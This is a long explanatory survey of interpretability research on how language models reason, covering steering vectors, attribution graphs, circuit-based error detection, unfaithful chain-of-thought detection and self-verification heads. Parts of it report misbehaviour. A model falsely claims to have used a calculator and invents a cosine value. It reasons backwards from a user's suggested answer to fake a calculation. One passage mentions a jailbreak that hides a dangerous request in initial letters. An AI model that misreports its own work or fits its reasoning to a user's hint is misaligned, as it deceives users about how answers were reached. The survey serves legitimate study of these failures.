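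The contrast between training methods is less certain than the revised figures make it look. Two distilled pairs recovered 57% and 58% of the gap on MATH-500 in 2025, but under the revised method the same pairs belong to a group that averages about 11%. The 2025 hybrid tried several steering strengths at each position and kept the token to which the reasoning model gave the highest probability. It also had a general vector, which captured how the reasoning model's text differs from the base model's regardless of category. The revised method trains only the category vectors and the network that sets their strength.

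Ablations from the 2025 version show how much the general vector mattered. The researchers ran them on Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B, the most successful pair.

| Version of the hybrid | MATH-500 | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| General vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| Random vectors in place of the category vectors | 77.2% | 60% |
| Category chosen at random for each token | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |

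The general vector alone recovered more than half of the gap. Adding the right category vectors at the right moments recovered roughly another third of the gap, or 38 problems out of 500. This gain is probably real, but the same base model scored 59.4% in one row of the earlier table and 63.4% in another, so scores can differ by a few points even when the model hasn't changed.

An independent attempt to reproduce the method had less success. In *Reproducibility Report*, Nasvytis (2025) rebuilt the hybrid for the smallest pair in the table and tested it on 500 GSM8K problems. The base model scored 78.4%, the reasoning model 70.2% and the hybrid 59.4%. The original scores were 83.8%, 80.8% and 80.8%. In this pair the reasoning model scored lower than its base model, so there was no gap to recover and the result is weak evidence for or against the main claim. Nasvytis also extracted the final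 numbers with a program instead of paying for a language model to grade the answers, and the program missed some correct ones. But the same program scored the base model's answers, and steering still lowered the score by 19 points.

### What the reasoning model contributes

The hybrid consults the reasoning model at every token, so the base model never reasons on its own. In the 2025 version, the researchers argued that 15 vectors hold too little information to dictate the right words for hundreds of different problems. That is true of the vectors themselves, but the reasoning model also chooses which one to use and where. Suppose it steers 120 tokens in an answer of 1,000, choosing among 15 categories each time. The choice of categories can carry up to 120 × log₂ 15, or about 470 bits, and the choice of positions about 525 more. Picking one answer out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits. These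 figures are upper limits, and nothing suggests that the categories spell out answers, but the small number of vectors doesn't rule out the reasoning model passing on information about the particular problem.

A simpler experiment shows how far such help can go. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, used no steering vectors at all. They let a reasoning model write single tokens where it disagreed strongly with the base model, and gave control straight back. They measured disagreement with

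s = −Σ p_base(token) · log p_reasoning(token)

If the base model gives "The" a probability of 0.9 and "Wait" 0.1, while the reasoning model gives them 0.01 and 0.99, the score is about 4.1. If both models give them 0.9 and 0.1, the score is about 0.3.

The base model was Qwen3-0.6B-Base and the helper was the much larger Qwen3-8B. When the helper wrote about 4% of the tokens, average accuracy on six sets of math problems rose from 13.0% to 29.1%. At 13% of the tokens, accuracy reached 52.4%, above the 43.4% of the small model's reasoning version. By Shen and colleagues' measure, this was a 157% recovery. When the helper wrote a random 25% of the tokens, accuracy was only 26.4%, so the gain depended heavily on which tokens the helper wrote.

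Shen and colleagues emphasise that the helper mostly corrected planning. Words such as "wait", "let" and "therefore" made up 33% of the helper's tokens that they could classify, compared with 1.9% in the base model's own text. The other two-thirds were numbers, variables and mathematical symbols, so the helper may have supplied some results as well as plans. The experiment shows that a base model can do much of the writing once another model has made the important choices, and that a method can recover a large share of the gap without identifying the right behaviours.

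Part of the gap may also reflect the prompt. In the revised study, the base model and the hybrid received only a question and the letter "A:", while the reasoning models were also told to reason step by step. Venhoff et al. chose this so that any reasoning would come from the steering, but giving the base model the same instruction might have closed some of the gap. He et al. greatly raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy just by starting a chain of thought, and the hybrid could gain accuracy the same way. The dictionaries for the three smaller Open-Reasoner-Zero models fit this explanation, since they have categories for planning, calculation and stating the answer, but none for backtracking. In the smallest model, 32% of the steered tokens on GSM8K fell under "Answer Declarations". Prompting can't explain all of the hybrid's gains, since the 2025 base models did receive a chain-of-thought prompt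 and the hybrid with QwQ-32B still gained 21 points.

The low figure for distilled models has other possible explanations too. The researchers trained the vectors on traces cut off at 2,048 tokens, and R1's distilled models often write several times as much. The vectors would then have been trained mainly on the openings, where a model restates the problem, and the hybrid for the 14-billion-parameter model mostly did the same. The two groups also differ in more than training method, since all four distilled models imitate R1 and all four models in the other group come from one family. The fairest comparison is between Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and the distilled 32-billion-parameter model, which share Qwen2.5-32B as their base.

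Even a complete recovery would leave the individual steps unexplained. In one published example, the task is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The hybrid first arrived at 1, judged that too low, and then tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, whose absolute values add up to the correct answer, 17. The unsteered base model got the problem wrong. Steering may well have led the hybrid to doubt its first answer and try specific values, but no category vector contains 8, −8 and 1. The base model produced those numbers, and the experiment doesn't show how.

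### Other dictionaries for whole steps

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, also trained an SAE on steps, but used it to steer the reasoning model itself. They recorded the activation of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B at the line break after each step and learned 2,048 features. GPT-5 labelled steps as reflection, backtracking or other, and the researchers averaged the features specific to reflection into one direction w of length 1. At each line break they then replaced the activation h with one of these:

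h − (w · h)w, which removes the component along w

h + (w · h)w, which doubles it

Their example, also used in the ReasonScore study, is a problem about the polar coordinates of (0, 3). The model reflected four times without steering, twice with the component removed and six times with it doubled, and gave the same correct answer each time. On the 2025 AIME, varying the steering strength changed the average number of reflection steps from 90.5 to between 58.6 and 166.9.

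These interventions acted on the model's last layer, so, like the last-layer steering discussed earlier, they could work only by changing the word that opens the next step. A second vector, chosen to make the model's predictions more certain, replaced openings such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" with numbers and other signs of calculation. It cut reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9, while accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30. The behaviours are easy to control, but most of them seem to have contributed little to these answers.

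Yang and colleagues designed their step-level SAE to capture only what a step adds to the text before it. The encoder turns the context and the step into a list of feature strengths, and the decoder reconstructs the step from that list and the context. Because the decoder already has the context, the features don't need to repeat it. To test this, the researchers encoded a step from one problem and decoded it with the context of another. Language models judging the results found almost nothing left over from the first problem, with average scores of 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5.

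Probes on these features identified correct steps in GSM8K with 79% to 81% accuracy, compared with 70% for always choosing the more common label. On MATH-500, probes on pooled token-level features were slightly better at identifying correct steps (87%, compared with 83% to 86%) but worse at judging whether a step followed logically. Yang and colleagues infer that language models partly encode whether a step is correct while writing it. But their encoder is a separately trained language model that takes the finished step as input, so the probes show that correctness can be predicted from the text, not that the original model encoded it while writing.

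### What base models already contain

Researchers who disagree about whether reasoning features exist before reasoning training have often asked different questions. Galichin and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with its distilled version and found that an SAE mostly didn't find the same directions in the base model as in the distilled one. Ward and colleagues studied the same two models and found that the base model's activations already mark the places where backtracking would follow. These findings are compatible because a base model can mark those places without having the features that act on them. The adapter experiments on a distilled Qwen model support this account.

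Another test is to give a base model many attempts at each problem. The Decoder reported on research led by Yang Yue at Tsinghua University, which found that reinforcement learning made models more likely to be right on the first attempt but did not let them solve problems that their base models couldn't. A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a probability of 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or over 99%, of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. Training that raised the rate from 2% to 80% would be very useful, but by this standard it would add no new ability. The finding covers the models and training runs in that study, and a model given many attempts can also reach a right answer by luck.

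The training method explains much of the remaining disagreement. Studies that found new features mostly examined distilled models, which have learned to imitate another model's writing style, and an SAE trained on that writing will find features for that style. Models trained with reinforcement learning tend to stay closer to the base model's style. For example, most of the models that Kou and colleagues examined became much more accurate without starting to use the word "wait". So it is unsurprising that vectors in the base model can reproduce more of what reinforcement learning changed than of what distillation changed.

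It is harder to tell whether distillation adds new ways of making inferences or mainly a new style that leads the base model to use abilities it already had. The 2025 hybrid for Llama recovered only 3.5% of the gap on MATH-500. When Shen and colleagues let the distilled model write about 20% of the tokens for the same base model, they recovered about 91%. Their measure is more generous than ordinary accuracy because it counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds. For the small Qwen model, the same intervention recovered 91% by that measure and 53% by accuracy. Even so, the difference between the two Llama results suggests that base Llama can continue a good line of reasoning much better than the category vectors could start one, though some of the distilled model's tokens may have been results that base Llama could not have worked out itself.

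## Tracing the computation behind single reasoning steps

Steering a base model towards "Performing Calculation Steps" may make it calculate, but that doesn't explain how it arrives at the number it writes. Some researchers instead pick one word or number in an answer and work backwards through the model to find what produced it, usually with an attribution graph. In the clearest case, they found an intermediate conclusion inside the model and replaced it with another, and the model gave the new answer they expected.

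### How to build an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues first replace the model's MLP layers with transcoders, whose features can each add to the output of their own layer and all later layers. Their largest set for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with about 235 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. The graph therefore includes error nodes, which represent what the transcoders do not reproduce. With these nodes, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model on the prompt being traced, but the graph does not explain where the errors come from or what they mean.

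Next, the researchers freeze attention. They record how strongly each attention head attends to each token in the original run and hold those strengths fixed. They also fix the factors by which the model rescales its activations. The total input to any feature is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

contribution of s to t = a × w

Here a is the strength of the source feature s, and w is the combined weight of all direct paths from s to the target t, including those through the frozen attention heads.

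Suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the invented graph below, the "Dallas" feature has a strength of 4 and the "capital" feature has a strength of 2. The strength of the "Texas" feature equals its total input, 2.5.

| Source | Target | Strength × weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas | 4 × 0.5 | 2 |
| Error node | Texas | (no feature) | 0.5 |
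| Texas | "Austin" | 2.5 × 2 | 5 |
| Capital | "Austin" | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| Dallas | "Austin" | 4 × 0.25 | 1 |

Texas contributes 5 of the 8 points in the score for "Austin". To measure indirect influence, the researchers convert each target's inputs into shares, ignoring their signs, and multiply the shares along each path. Dallas supplies 80% of the input to Texas, and Texas supplies 62.5% of the score for "Austin". Dallas therefore has an influence of 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 on "Austin" through Texas, plus 0.125 directly. The error node has an influence of 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.125 through Texas.

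Pruning keeps the most influential nodes, by default those that together account for about 80% of the total influence. In this small graph, it removes only the error node. In a real graph, it removes about 90% of the nodes, but hundreds can remain. The researchers therefore group features with similar roles by hand and name each group, for example "Texas".

The finished graph is a hypothesis, because the replacement could reach the same output differently from the original model. Researchers test it by changing features in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the actual effect of removing the first feature. The graphs predicted effects a few layers later reasonably well, but were much less accurate for effects many layers later.

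The term "attribution graph" can also mean a graph that connects generated text to the prompt and to earlier generated text, without identifying features inside the model. Walker and Ewetz (2025) use it this way in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the Dallas prompt to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. A model could answer "Austin" without representing Texas, because Dallas and Austin often appear together in its training data. The graph showed one route from Dallas to Texas and then, together with features for saying a capital, to Austin, and another directly from Dallas to Austin.

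The researchers then suppressed each group of features by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal strength. When they suppressed "Dallas", the Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. So one part of the circuit determines which state the answer concerns, and the other what kind of answer to give.

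For the main test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

The answer "Sacramento" is much stronger evidence than a longer or more hesitant answer would be, because a disturbance unrelated to California would be very unlikely to produce it. This result shows that the model uses the state's identity to choose the city.

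The swap alone doesn't show that the California features represent only the state. Both prompts ask for a capital, so the model would also say "Sacramento" if those features carried the final answer from the Oakland prompt. The graph is evidence against this, because it has separate features for saying "Sacramento" and the researchers activated only the California group. A cleaner test would activate the same group in a question about the state's largest city, where the answer should become "Los Angeles".

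Lindsey and colleagues made similar swaps with other places. Places that weren't US states needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because their features fit less naturally into the circuit. The paper reports only a handful of these examples and doesn't give a success rate over many pairs of prompts, as causal abstraction studies do. The examples also concern reasoning the model does internally, before it writes anything.

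### How the model adds two numbers

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59, one of the many small calculations that written mathematics depends on. The model works out the last digit and the approximate size of the sum separately, rather than adding the digits and carrying the one as a person would on paper. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate features for a sum ending in 5, while other sets of features estimate the sum at around 92. These results combine into 95 only near the end of the model.

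Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" made the model answer 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the separation into two paths better than it supports any exact account of what happens when one path fails.

The graphs also show how searches for reasoning features can pick out the wrong ones. On addition prompts, Lindsey and colleagues found many features that represent only the presence of mathematics, and others that make numbers in general more likely. These circuits, which they call "boring", are necessary but don't determine which number the model writes. A comparison between mathematical and ordinary text would rank such features highly, and removing them could badly damage the model's answers.

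### Real, invented and backward calculations

Lindsey and colleagues used the graphs to check whether three written calculations matched what the model did internally. In the first, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph showed that it took the square root of 64 to get 8, as its written steps implied.

The second problem required the cosine of 23423, which the model can't work out directly. It wrote that it used a calculator, though it had no access to one, and gave a value. The graph showed no sign of a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making a claim without regard for whether it is true. They acknowledge that the graph might have missed something the model did, such as favouring values close to 1 or −1, which are the most likely cosines of a random angle.

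In the third problem, the model again had to find this cosine and multiply it by 5, but this time the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. In the graph, features for the suggested 4 combined with features for the 5 to produce 4 / 5 = 0.8, which the model then presented as the cosine. It had worked backwards from the user's answer to find an intermediate value that would lead to it.

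With the angle in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, so a rough calculation that didn't use the suggested answer might also have given 0.8. Two tests count against this explanation. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. And when the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model consistently wrote a chain that ended at the new suggestion. Changing the suggestion in the square root problem had no such effect. The model sometimes questioned its work, but it always returned to 8 and the right answer.

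Changing the hint is enough to show that the written calculation follows it, and this doesn't require looking inside the model. The graph also shows the intermediate step, a division that appears nowhere in the model's text. It doesn't explain why the model used the hint, which probably depends on attention. The researchers also knew roughly what they were looking for, so the example doesn't show that they would notice a backward calculation they had no reason to suspect.

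### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and they say even those cover a small fraction of what the model does.

Frozen attention is one of the main reasons these graphs fail. In one example, a user hid a dangerous request in the first letters of a phrase. The model began to comply, then began to refuse in its second sentence, which opened with "However". The graph suggested that features for the start of a sentence were partly responsible. When the researchers switched these features off but kept attention frozen, the model still refused, usually without the "However". When they let attention change too, the model continued to comply. The features mattered mainly through their effect on attention, which the graph held fixed. Anthropic's researchers have since extended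 the graphs to trace attention as well.

A circuit can also be hard to recognise across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Each feature seemed to cover only some of the contexts where the model outputs the word. If the same is true of a reasoning step, a researcher who traces it on two prompts may find different features and not know whether the mechanism is the same.

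Some of the checks are weaker than they appear. The interventions hold everything before a chosen layer at its altered value, so effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's output, such as the change to "Sacramento".

### Telling right steps from wrong ones

Reading graphs by hand limits researchers to a few examples. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) made a graph for each written step and trained a classifier to recognise the graphs of wrong steps. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gave each MLP layer its own transcoder with 131,072 features, 128 of which were active at a time.

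The model solved Boolean expressions such as "(True or False) and True", arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, and GSM8K problems. A program can check the answers in the first two sets, and the researchers kept a step only if the program and a larger language model agreed on whether it was right. For GSM8K, they relied on the larger model. They discarded everything after the first mistake in a chain, because a later step can be correct arithmetic on a wrong number.

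They reduced each pruned graph to three groups of measurements:

- **Overall statistics:** the number of active features, the probability of the most likely next token and the uncertainty of the prediction.
- **Node statistics:** the average and highest feature strengths, the influence of features and error nodes, and the number of active features at each layer.
- **Shape:** how densely the nodes connect, whether a few nodes act as hubs, and how short the path is from the prompt to the output.

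The table gives each method's AUC for telling wrong steps from right ones, as a percentage, so random guessing scores 50. Black-box methods use only the model's output scores, while grey-box methods use the model's activations.

| Method | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best black-box method | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |
| Best grey-box method | 53.6 | 69.4 | 56.5 |
| Graphs, trained on Boolean | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
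| Graphs, trained on arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| Graphs, trained on GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| Graphs, trained on all three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |

When the researchers trained and tested on the same kind of problem, the graphs beat every baseline. Even so, most of the arithmetic steps flagged as wrong would be correct. Only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong, and a classifier set to catch 95% of errors would also flag 37% of correct steps. In 1,000 steps, it would catch about 11 of the 12 errors and flag about 366 correct steps. The Boolean result is less certain because only 0.2% of the Boolean steps were wrong, which leaves roughly 50 errors in the test set.

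The classifier transferred poorly between tasks. After training on arithmetic, it scored 57.0 on GSM8K, although GSM8K solutions are full of arithmetic, and two of the other transfers were worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different kinds of reasoning have different signatures. Some difference is expected, since many GSM8K mistakes come from choosing the wrong quantity rather than miscalculating. But a classifier that had learned each task's format, or how hard its problems looked, would also transfer poorly. The model's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 94.8% with three operators to 52.8% with ten, and longer expressions may well produce larger graphs. Difficulty can't explain all of the graphs' advantage, because it remained when the researchers compared problems with equal numbers of operators. The length of a step and its position in the chain might explain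 some of the rest, but no baseline uses only those two measurements.

The graphs also don't quite capture the computation of the step itself. Zhao and colleagues traced back from the last token of each finished step, where the model is predicting what comes next. For the step "7 × 14 = 98", the model has already written the 98. Tracing from the end of the previous step instead lowered the AUC from 92.5 to 86.0 for arithmetic and from 75.9 to 68.7 for Boolean expressions, with almost no change on GSM8K. Much of the signal is therefore present before the model writes the step, but some of it may be a reaction to the mistake rather than its cause.

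Removing the measurements of the graph's shape hurt the classifier least. Its arithmetic score fell from 92.5 to 90.9, while removing the node statistics lowered it to 88.3. The classifier seems to depend more on how strongly features are active than on how they connect.

### Correcting an error with one feature

Zhao and colleagues then used the graphs to correct two mistakes. In the first, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It found that 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 and ended up with 105. The classifier flagged the multiplication, and a feature associated with multiplying was unusually active in the graph. When the researchers set this feature to zero and had the model rewrite the step, it added 7 to 14, multiplied 21 by 7 and got the right answer, 147.

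In the second, the model had to evaluate −(5 + 4 × 9). It correctly calculated 41 for the brackets, but then subtracted it from −1 and answered −42. When the researchers amplified a multiplication feature just before this step, the model instead multiplied 41 by −1 and correctly answered −41.

Both interventions changed the conclusion in the intended direction, which most steering experiments on reasoning features have not done. However, the first feature was in the model's last layer, where it can only raise or lower the scores of output words. The faulty step began "Multiply 7 by the result" and the corrected one began "Add 7 to the result". Lowering the score of "Multiply" directly might have worked just as well, because once the model had written "Add", the rest of the step was easy. The second correction also changed the opening verb, from "Subtract" to "Multiply".

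The feature may be part of how the model chooses an operation. But the experiment doesn't trace why the model chose the wrong one, and with so few operations available, blocking multiplication leaves addition as the obvious alternative. The Dallas experiment is more specific, because the researchers supplied a particular state and the model used it to find a particular city. Zhao and colleagues call their corrections a proof of concept and report no success rate over a larger set of errors. They also found the two features by inspecting graphs. The classifier uses only summary statistics, which don't show what any feature represents.

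### Comparing circuits with the written chain

A reasoning step can be unfaithful without being wrong. Claude's backward calculation would have been unfaithful even if 0.8 had been the correct cosine. Shen, Tan and colleagues try to detect unfaithful chains automatically by comparing a summary of the model's circuits with a summary of what it wrote (*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, May 2026).

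To save computation, they trace only a few tokens in each sentence. They first discard tokens about which the model was very certain. They replace each remaining token with an alternative, let the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measure how much the sentence's meaning and the model's next predictions change. The final score for a token is

importance = N × (1 + βH)

N is the size of that change and H is the model's uncertainty, both rescaled from 0 to 1, and β sets how much the uncertainty counts. They trace a graph from the sentence's last top-scoring token, using only the top-scoring tokens as sources. A neural network then compresses the graph into a vector.

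The summary of the written sentence is the average of the model's activations at one middle layer, which a second small network converts into the same format. This gives two lists of vectors, one from the circuits and one from the sentences. In each list, the researchers link every sentence to the later ones:

link = (1 if the sentences are adjacent, otherwise 0) + λ × similarity

Negative similarities count as zero. Suppose λ is 0.5, and the first sentence's written summary has a similarity of 0.6 to the second and 0.2 to the third. The links are 1.3 and 0.1, so 93% of the first sentence's connection goes to the second. If the corresponding similarities between circuits are 0 and 0.9, the links are 1 and 0.45, and only 69% goes to the second. The method adds differences like this one to differences between the vectors themselves to get a measure called the Fused Gromov–Wasserstein distance.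 It classifies a chain as unfaithful if this distance is large.

Shen, Tan and colleagues report better detection than existing methods on four datasets, with less computation than tracing full circuits. The score is harder to interpret than a graph read by hand. Both summaries come from the model's activations, so the score doesn't directly compare the computation with the meaning of the text. The benchmark's labels come from observable signs of unfaithfulness, not from knowledge of what the model computed, so a detector could learn to match them without measuring the computation correctly. A high score also doesn't identify the hidden step, whereas the graph of the cosine problem showed that the step was 4 divided by 5.

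### Cost and scale

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training their kind of transcoder for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI. Training one for the 9-billion-parameter version, with more features and more training text, would take about 3,840 hours. Researchers train the transcoder once per model, but they have to interpret every graph separately. Lindsey and colleagues say the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours, before any follow-up tests. In a summary of the same research, Anthropic estimates a few hours for prompts of only tens of words, and expects that chains of thousands of words will need better methods and perhaps help from AI.

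Each graph explains one token. If a graph takes two hours, tracing every token of a 7,000-token answer would take 14,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. Most tokens wouldn't need a graph, but someone would have to work out which ones did. Hu and colleagues traced a "Wait" that came after about 1,100 tokens of reasoning, which shows that graphs can be made for tokens deep inside a long trace, though they traced only that word. Zhao and colleagues labelled about 290,000 steps and avoided reading most of the graphs by reducing them to statistics. They still say the method takes orders of magnitude more computation than simpler detectors, too much for a practical verifier.

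The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Claude 3.5 Haiku came out in October 2024 as Anthropic's lightweight model, and the chains of thought in its examples are short. In a review of work by several groups, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen list open tools that first supported models of 1 and 2 billion parameters and later one of 4 billion. Zhao and colleagues avoided reasoning models because searching and backtracking could obscure the computation of a single step. In a long trace, a step may depend on a result from thousands of tokens earlier, which the model has to find through attention. A graph with frozen attention would show that the result reached the step, but not how the model located it.

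## How a model trained on one number puzzle checks its own work

A step in a long trace is hard to analyse when nobody knows in advance what computation it requires. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training a model on one puzzle, Countdown, where checking an answer means comparing one number with another. They found three attention heads that the model needs to recognise a correct solution, though they don't claim to have found the whole circuit.

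### The puzzle and the training

A Countdown player gets three or four numbers and a target, and has to reach the target by combining the numbers with basic arithmetic, using each at most once. Lee and colleagues started from the base model Qwen2.5-3B and trained it by reinforcement learning, using DeepSeek's recipe for R1-Zero. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the trained model made these attempts:

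| Attempt | Result the model wrote | Verdict the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 40 − 14 − 20 | −10 | not 28 |
| 40 − 14 + 20 | 46 | not 28 |
| 40 + 14 − 20 | 34 | not 28 |
| 40 + 14 + 20 | 74 | not 28 |
| 40 × 14 / 20 | 28 | this works |

The first result should be 6, but the mistake did no harm here. In another trace, a similar mistake made the model miss the solution. The numbers were 3, 87 and 38, and the target was 46. The model wrote that 87 − 38 − 3 is 113 and rejected that combination, although the correct result is 46. On the next line, it correctly worked out 87 − 38 as 49. "Self-verification" in this study therefore means comparing the written result with the target, not checking the arithmetic.

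Training on rewards tends to make a model's output less varied, which researchers call mode collapse. This is usually a drawback, but here it made almost every attempt end in "(this works)" or "(not 28)", so the researchers knew where to look for the verdict. The wording just before the verdict is the same for right and wrong attempts, so a feature for hesitant phrases could not separate them, although it could separate reasoning traces from web pages.

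### From the verdict back to the MLP layers

Lee and colleagues first worked backwards from the output. At each layer, they trained a probe to predict the verdict from the activation after the model had written a result but before it wrote the opening bracket. Accuracy usually stayed above 90% after the first few layers. Adding the probe's direction to layers 24 to 36 could also change the verdict. With a target of 46, the steered model calculated 49 + 3 = 52 and then wrote that it had found the answer. The researchers give only a few such examples and treat steering as a side experiment.

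They then looked for the weights that produce this direction. The output of each of Qwen's MLP layers is a sum of fixed vectors v, each multiplied by a strength m that depends on the activation x:

MLP output = Σ m_j · v_j

m_j = SiLU(g_j · x) × (u_j · x)

Here g_j and u_j are learned weights, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. At each layer, the researchers selected the 50 vectors most similar to the probe's direction for a solved puzzle (success vectors) and the 50 most similar to its direction for an unsolved one (failure vectors). Some of the success vectors promote words such as "yes", "exactly" and "correctly". Some of the failure vectors promote Chinese words meaning "failed" or "not enough".

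Removing the success vectors from the second half of the model weakened the verdict but did not reverse it. The probability of "this" after a correct solution fell from 0.98 to between 0.51 and 0.70 (the paper gives three different figures).

Removing the failure vectors as well made the model miss more correct solutions, which seems backwards. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the shape of SiLU. ReLU turns −1 into 0, but SiLU turns it into about −0.27, so an inactive failure vector can still enter the sum with a small negative strength. A vector for "failed" with a negative strength pushes the model towards words like "successful", and removing the vector removes that push.

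### From the target forward to the attention heads

The target is in the prompt, and only attention can bring it to the position where the model marks its result as right or wrong. Lee and colleagues therefore looked for attention heads that put at least 10% of their attention on the target when the model had just written a correct result. They found 33 such heads among the model's 576, nearly all at or before layer 22 of 36.

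The study calls these previous-token heads, meaning heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current token. After the model writes 28, such a head would attend to the 28 in the prompt, and the match would signal success. But matching an earlier number can't be enough on its own. In one published trace with a target of 74, the model reaches 52 four times and rejects it each time, although 52 is already in the text from the second attempt onwards. Something must distinguish the target from other repeated numbers, and the study does not identify it.

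To find the most important heads, the researchers ranked them by how strongly each head's output weights would activate the success vectors. They switched off heads one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, until the model failed on every test puzzle. This took only three heads, all in layer 17.

The main test used 300 puzzles that the model normally solved and recognised as solved. Each time the model was about to give a verdict, the researchers switched off one set of components.

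| Components switched off | Share of their kind | Effect on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Success vectors, layers 18 to 36 | 0.45% | "This" becomes less likely but usually stays on top |
| Success and failure vectors | 0.9% | The model misses more solutions |
| 33 attention heads | 5.7% | The model misses nearly all solutions |
| 3 attention heads | 0.5% | The model misses nearly all solutions |

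Without the three heads, the model labelled correct solutions as wrong and kept trying new combinations. The activity of most success vectors also fell to around zero or below. The heads carry the result of the comparison, and the MLP vectors help turn it into words.

These counts include partial successes, in which the model first rejected a correct solution and then accepted it. The researchers used random sets of 3 and 33 heads as controls. A stricter control would draw three heads at random from the 33 that attend to the target. Other ways of ranking the heads produced larger sets, of up to 17 heads, so three random heads from the 33 would probably not be enough. One head in layer 17 appears in every set.

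### The same parts in two other models

Lee and colleagues repeated the interventions on the base model, which they prompted with five solved puzzles so that it would follow the same format. Switching off the 33 heads again disrupted nearly every verdict, but switching off the three heads did so less often. They suggest that the base model could already make the comparison and that reinforcement learning concentrated it in fewer heads. This fits the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning builds on abilities the base model already has.

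They also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model. It contains similar success and failure vectors, but its attention heads were much harder to narrow down. When they lowered the threshold to 5% of attention, 552 of its 1,920 heads qualified, and the smallest set that reliably disrupted the verdict had 351 heads, or 18% of the total. Intervening on so many heads does little to identify which ones do the checking.

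Even then, the larger model usually recovered. It would reject a correct solution and then write "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." This "wait" introduces a correction, unlike the hesitation that Hu and colleagues traced after a correct answer. Lee and colleagues take the recovery as a sign of a larger checking circuit. But they switched the heads off only when the model was due to give a verdict, so the same heads could have made the comparison a few tokens later. Keeping them off for the rest of the trace would distinguish the two explanations.

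### Which criteria the account meets

Lee and colleagues have good evidence that the three heads are necessary, because removing them changes the verdict as the account predicts. However, most attempts in a trace are wrong, so "not" is the usual verdict, and a model that lost the result of the comparison might default to it. The experiment shows that the heads help the model accept a solution, but not that they determine which number it accepts.

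An interchange intervention could test that. In the first example, the model calculates 40 + 14 − 20 = 34 and rejects it because the target is 28. A researcher could replace the three heads' outputs at that point with those from a run in which the target is 34. If these heads carry the result of the comparison, the model should write that 34 works. The steering examples make the model accept wrong results, but they bypass the comparison by adding the verdict's direction in late layers. Whether the heads are sufficient therefore remains untested.

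The account is also incomplete. The probes could predict the verdict well before layer 17, so either earlier heads had already compared the numbers or the probes used another clue, such as how many attempts the model had made. The researchers didn't test whether the heads and vectors alone reproduce the behaviour. Because the model always uses the same format, the experiment can't show whether the mechanism would still work if the wording changed.

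### Iteration heads

A year earlier, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (*Iteration Head*, 2024) had studied chain of thought in much simpler models, with two layers and one attention head per layer. They trained these models from scratch on tasks that require a running state. In the parity task, the input is a string of 0s and 1s, and after each digit the model writes 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the correct chain is 1, 1, 0, 1.

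To write each state, the model needs the previous state, which is the last token it wrote, and the next input digit, which it has to find. Suppose it is about to write the third state. The four digits are at positions 1 to 4, an end-of-input marker is at 5, and the first two states are at 6 and 7. The head in the first layer attends to the marker and retrieves its position. The first MLP layer then helps work out which digit comes next:

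7 − 5 + 1 = 3

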